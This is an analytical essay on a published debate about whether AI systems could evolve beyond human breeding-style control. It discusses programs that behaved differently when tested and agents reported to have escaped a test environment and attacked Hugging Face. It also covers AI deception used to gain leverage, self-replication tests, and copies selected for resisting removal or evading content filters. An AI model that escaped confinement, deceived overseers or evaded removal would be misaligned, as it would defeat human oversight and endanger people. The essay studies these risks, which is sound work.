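Müller, Steels and Szathmáry addressed the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and humans do not control reproduction. This resembles Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and going feral. Boudry published a commentary in the same journal in July, and the three researchers replied.

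The two sides agree on a good deal. Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be dangerous. Open Forum reports that Müller and colleagues accept that keeping control as breeders do makes a catastrophe less likely. According to Boudry, Müller and colleagues also do not claim, as Hendrycks does, that AI systems are already undergoing Darwinian evolution. The two sides disagree about whether breeding stays safe as the systems become more capable, and about how close the ecosystem scenario is.

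### Whether breeding stays safe

Müller and colleagues think domestic animals give false reassurance about AI, because people bred animals and crops for traits that have no effect on human control. Boudry's examples of such traits are fur colour, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that people will probably select AI systems for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

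Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades, and that the best ones now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is a good argument against the view that a wish to escape comes automatically with ability. But a chess computer only gets better at choosing moves, while a coding agent also gets better at finding faults in the software that confines it. Selection for ability can therefore make escape easier without giving the agent a motive to escape. Training might give it one, as it did for Qi and colleagues' model, or a user might tell the agent to escape.

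People can also select for controllability, as they did with dogs. Boudry says AI companies do this when they retrain models that behave deceptively, and he cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment. But companies can only retrain a model to correct misbehaviour they have found.

Rare failures are hard to find by watching what a system does. Müller and colleagues call such testing "phenotypic" because it examines behaviour and not the mechanism behind it. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, and would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If customers then give the model ten million tasks, they can expect about 100 disasters. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but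 the programs that evolved to get past Ofria's filter behaved differently when tested.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but says that breeders have always worked this way. Darwin made the same observation in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders' experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. But a new potato takes years of planting to spread, while a company can give millions of people a faulty model on the day it is released. The history of breeding shows that people can manage without understanding the mechanism when failures are local and there is time to notice them.

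The developer's tests of the open-weight model cover only the original version. Thousands of people independently fine-tune or merge the model, and any of them may change how it behaves in situations they never check. Müller and colleagues write that copying and modification by so many people "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that later users may select for traits the developer tried to remove, such as an ability to get past content filters.

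Boudry compares this to the way farmers and dog owners produced crops and breeds without a central plan. He thinks having many independent breeders makes it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere, because people want different things. He compares people who select for harmful traits to tobacco companies that design addictive cigarettes, since both cause real harm through human intentions rather than blind evolution.

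Diversity protects people only against traits that few breeders want. Dog breeds differ greatly in size and coat, but most tolerate people because most breeders wanted that. If most users of the open-weight model prefer versions that refuse fewer requests, refusals will decline in many lines at once, however much the users differ in other ways. This can happen without any user intending the overall result. Darwin called a similar process "unconscious selection" and used it in his argument to link deliberate breeding to selection in nature.

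The open-weight model fits neither scenario neatly. A person makes every copy, as in the breeder scenario, but nobody can stop other people from copying it, and the developer can't recall a dangerous version. Rana and Singh's complaint that the distinction needs measurable thresholds applies to cases like this one.

### How close the ecosystem scenario is

The open-weight model still needs people to copy it. Müller and colleagues think AI systems may soon copy themselves without people, and regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step in that direction. In their reply to Boudry, they argue that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, and use that leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. They also cite the self-replication tests by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these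 abilities, but a system that has them could start a lineage that evolves. The tests took place on machines that researchers had set up, so they make such a lineage more plausible but don't show that it is near.

Boudry says that AI systems have been under "total domestication" for their entire existence. A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* objects that agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. The attack is a reasonable objection to "total", because the agents acted outside the limits people had set. But it would be an ecosystem scenario only if the agents left copies that kept reproducing without human control.

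If an AI system escaped, it would start with the traits its developers gave it. Another reader, commenting on Boudry's earlier essay, points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. A trained model's docility could last even longer, because computers copy weights almost perfectly. It would be less likely to last if the copies also inherited notes or prompts that they could rewrite.

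The two sides also argue over a comparison with COVID-19. Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild hosts for hundreds of millions of years. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood them, and that they meant people already knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, and notes that many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. The virus's long history is a good reason not to expect a newly escaped AI system to be equally well adapted, although a system that already writes software would not have to evolve that ability.

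### Eradication that selects for resistance

If an AI system started to reproduce and evolve without human control, any imperfect attempt to remove it would favour the copies best able to avoid removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes this as one of the main warnings in *Evolvable AI*, and Boudry agrees with the warning.

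The danger is easy to miss at first because resistant copies can be rare. Suppose a program has a million ordinary copies and ten resistant ones. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, and the survivors multiply tenfold before the next clean-up. Over each cycle, ordinary copies fall to a tenth of their previous number, while resistant copies increase fivefold.

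| Clean-ups so far | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 10 | 31,250 |
| 8 | 0 | about 3,900,000 |

After three clean-ups, the number of copies has fallen by 99.8%, but after eight it is almost four times what it was at the start. If no resistant copies had existed or arisen, the same clean-ups would have removed the program. Defenders therefore do best to act while there are few copies, and to combine measures so that no single change to the program can defeat them all.

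The open-weight model faces a weaker form of this pressure. If a website deletes versions that lack safety restraints, the ones its checks miss will stay up. People might also rename such versions or move them elsewhere, so versions that evade the checks could spread without any model trying to evade them. But the model still depends on people, so a version that nobody wants stops spreading.

Boudry doesn't think a feral AI system would end the world. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Defenders would have well-behaved AI systems to help them. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

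Malware is a weaker precedent than it looks, because people write its important improvements. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. The record therefore shows that defenders can keep up with human authors, but it is much weaker evidence that they could keep up with programs that improve from one generation to the next.

The comparison with parasites is also selective, since a parasite that wiped out its only host would no longer be around for biologists to study. Boudry mentions one exception, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction. He replies that feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones, which is a fair point if the domesticated ones are at least as capable and remain under control.

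### How much precaution

Müller and colleagues think people should act before these questions are settled. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that, because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

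Boudry replies that precaution also causes harm. He says that opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose pollution killed tens of thousands of people, and that suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots led to deaths because COVID-19 caused far more clots. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but he questions how much expertise in machine learning helps anyone judge whether a system will have goals.

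The Rio wording meets part of his objection, because a measure that does more harm than good is not cost-effective. Müller and colleagues go further and say that only the worst outcome should guide action. That rule would justify almost any restriction, as long as someone could describe a bad enough disaster.

Both sides nevertheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but they would probably disagree about the open-weight model. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would forbid releasing the weights, because nobody can centrally control thousands of private copies. The ban Boudry supports would let people share and modify the model, as long as they did not turn it into an agent that copies itself.
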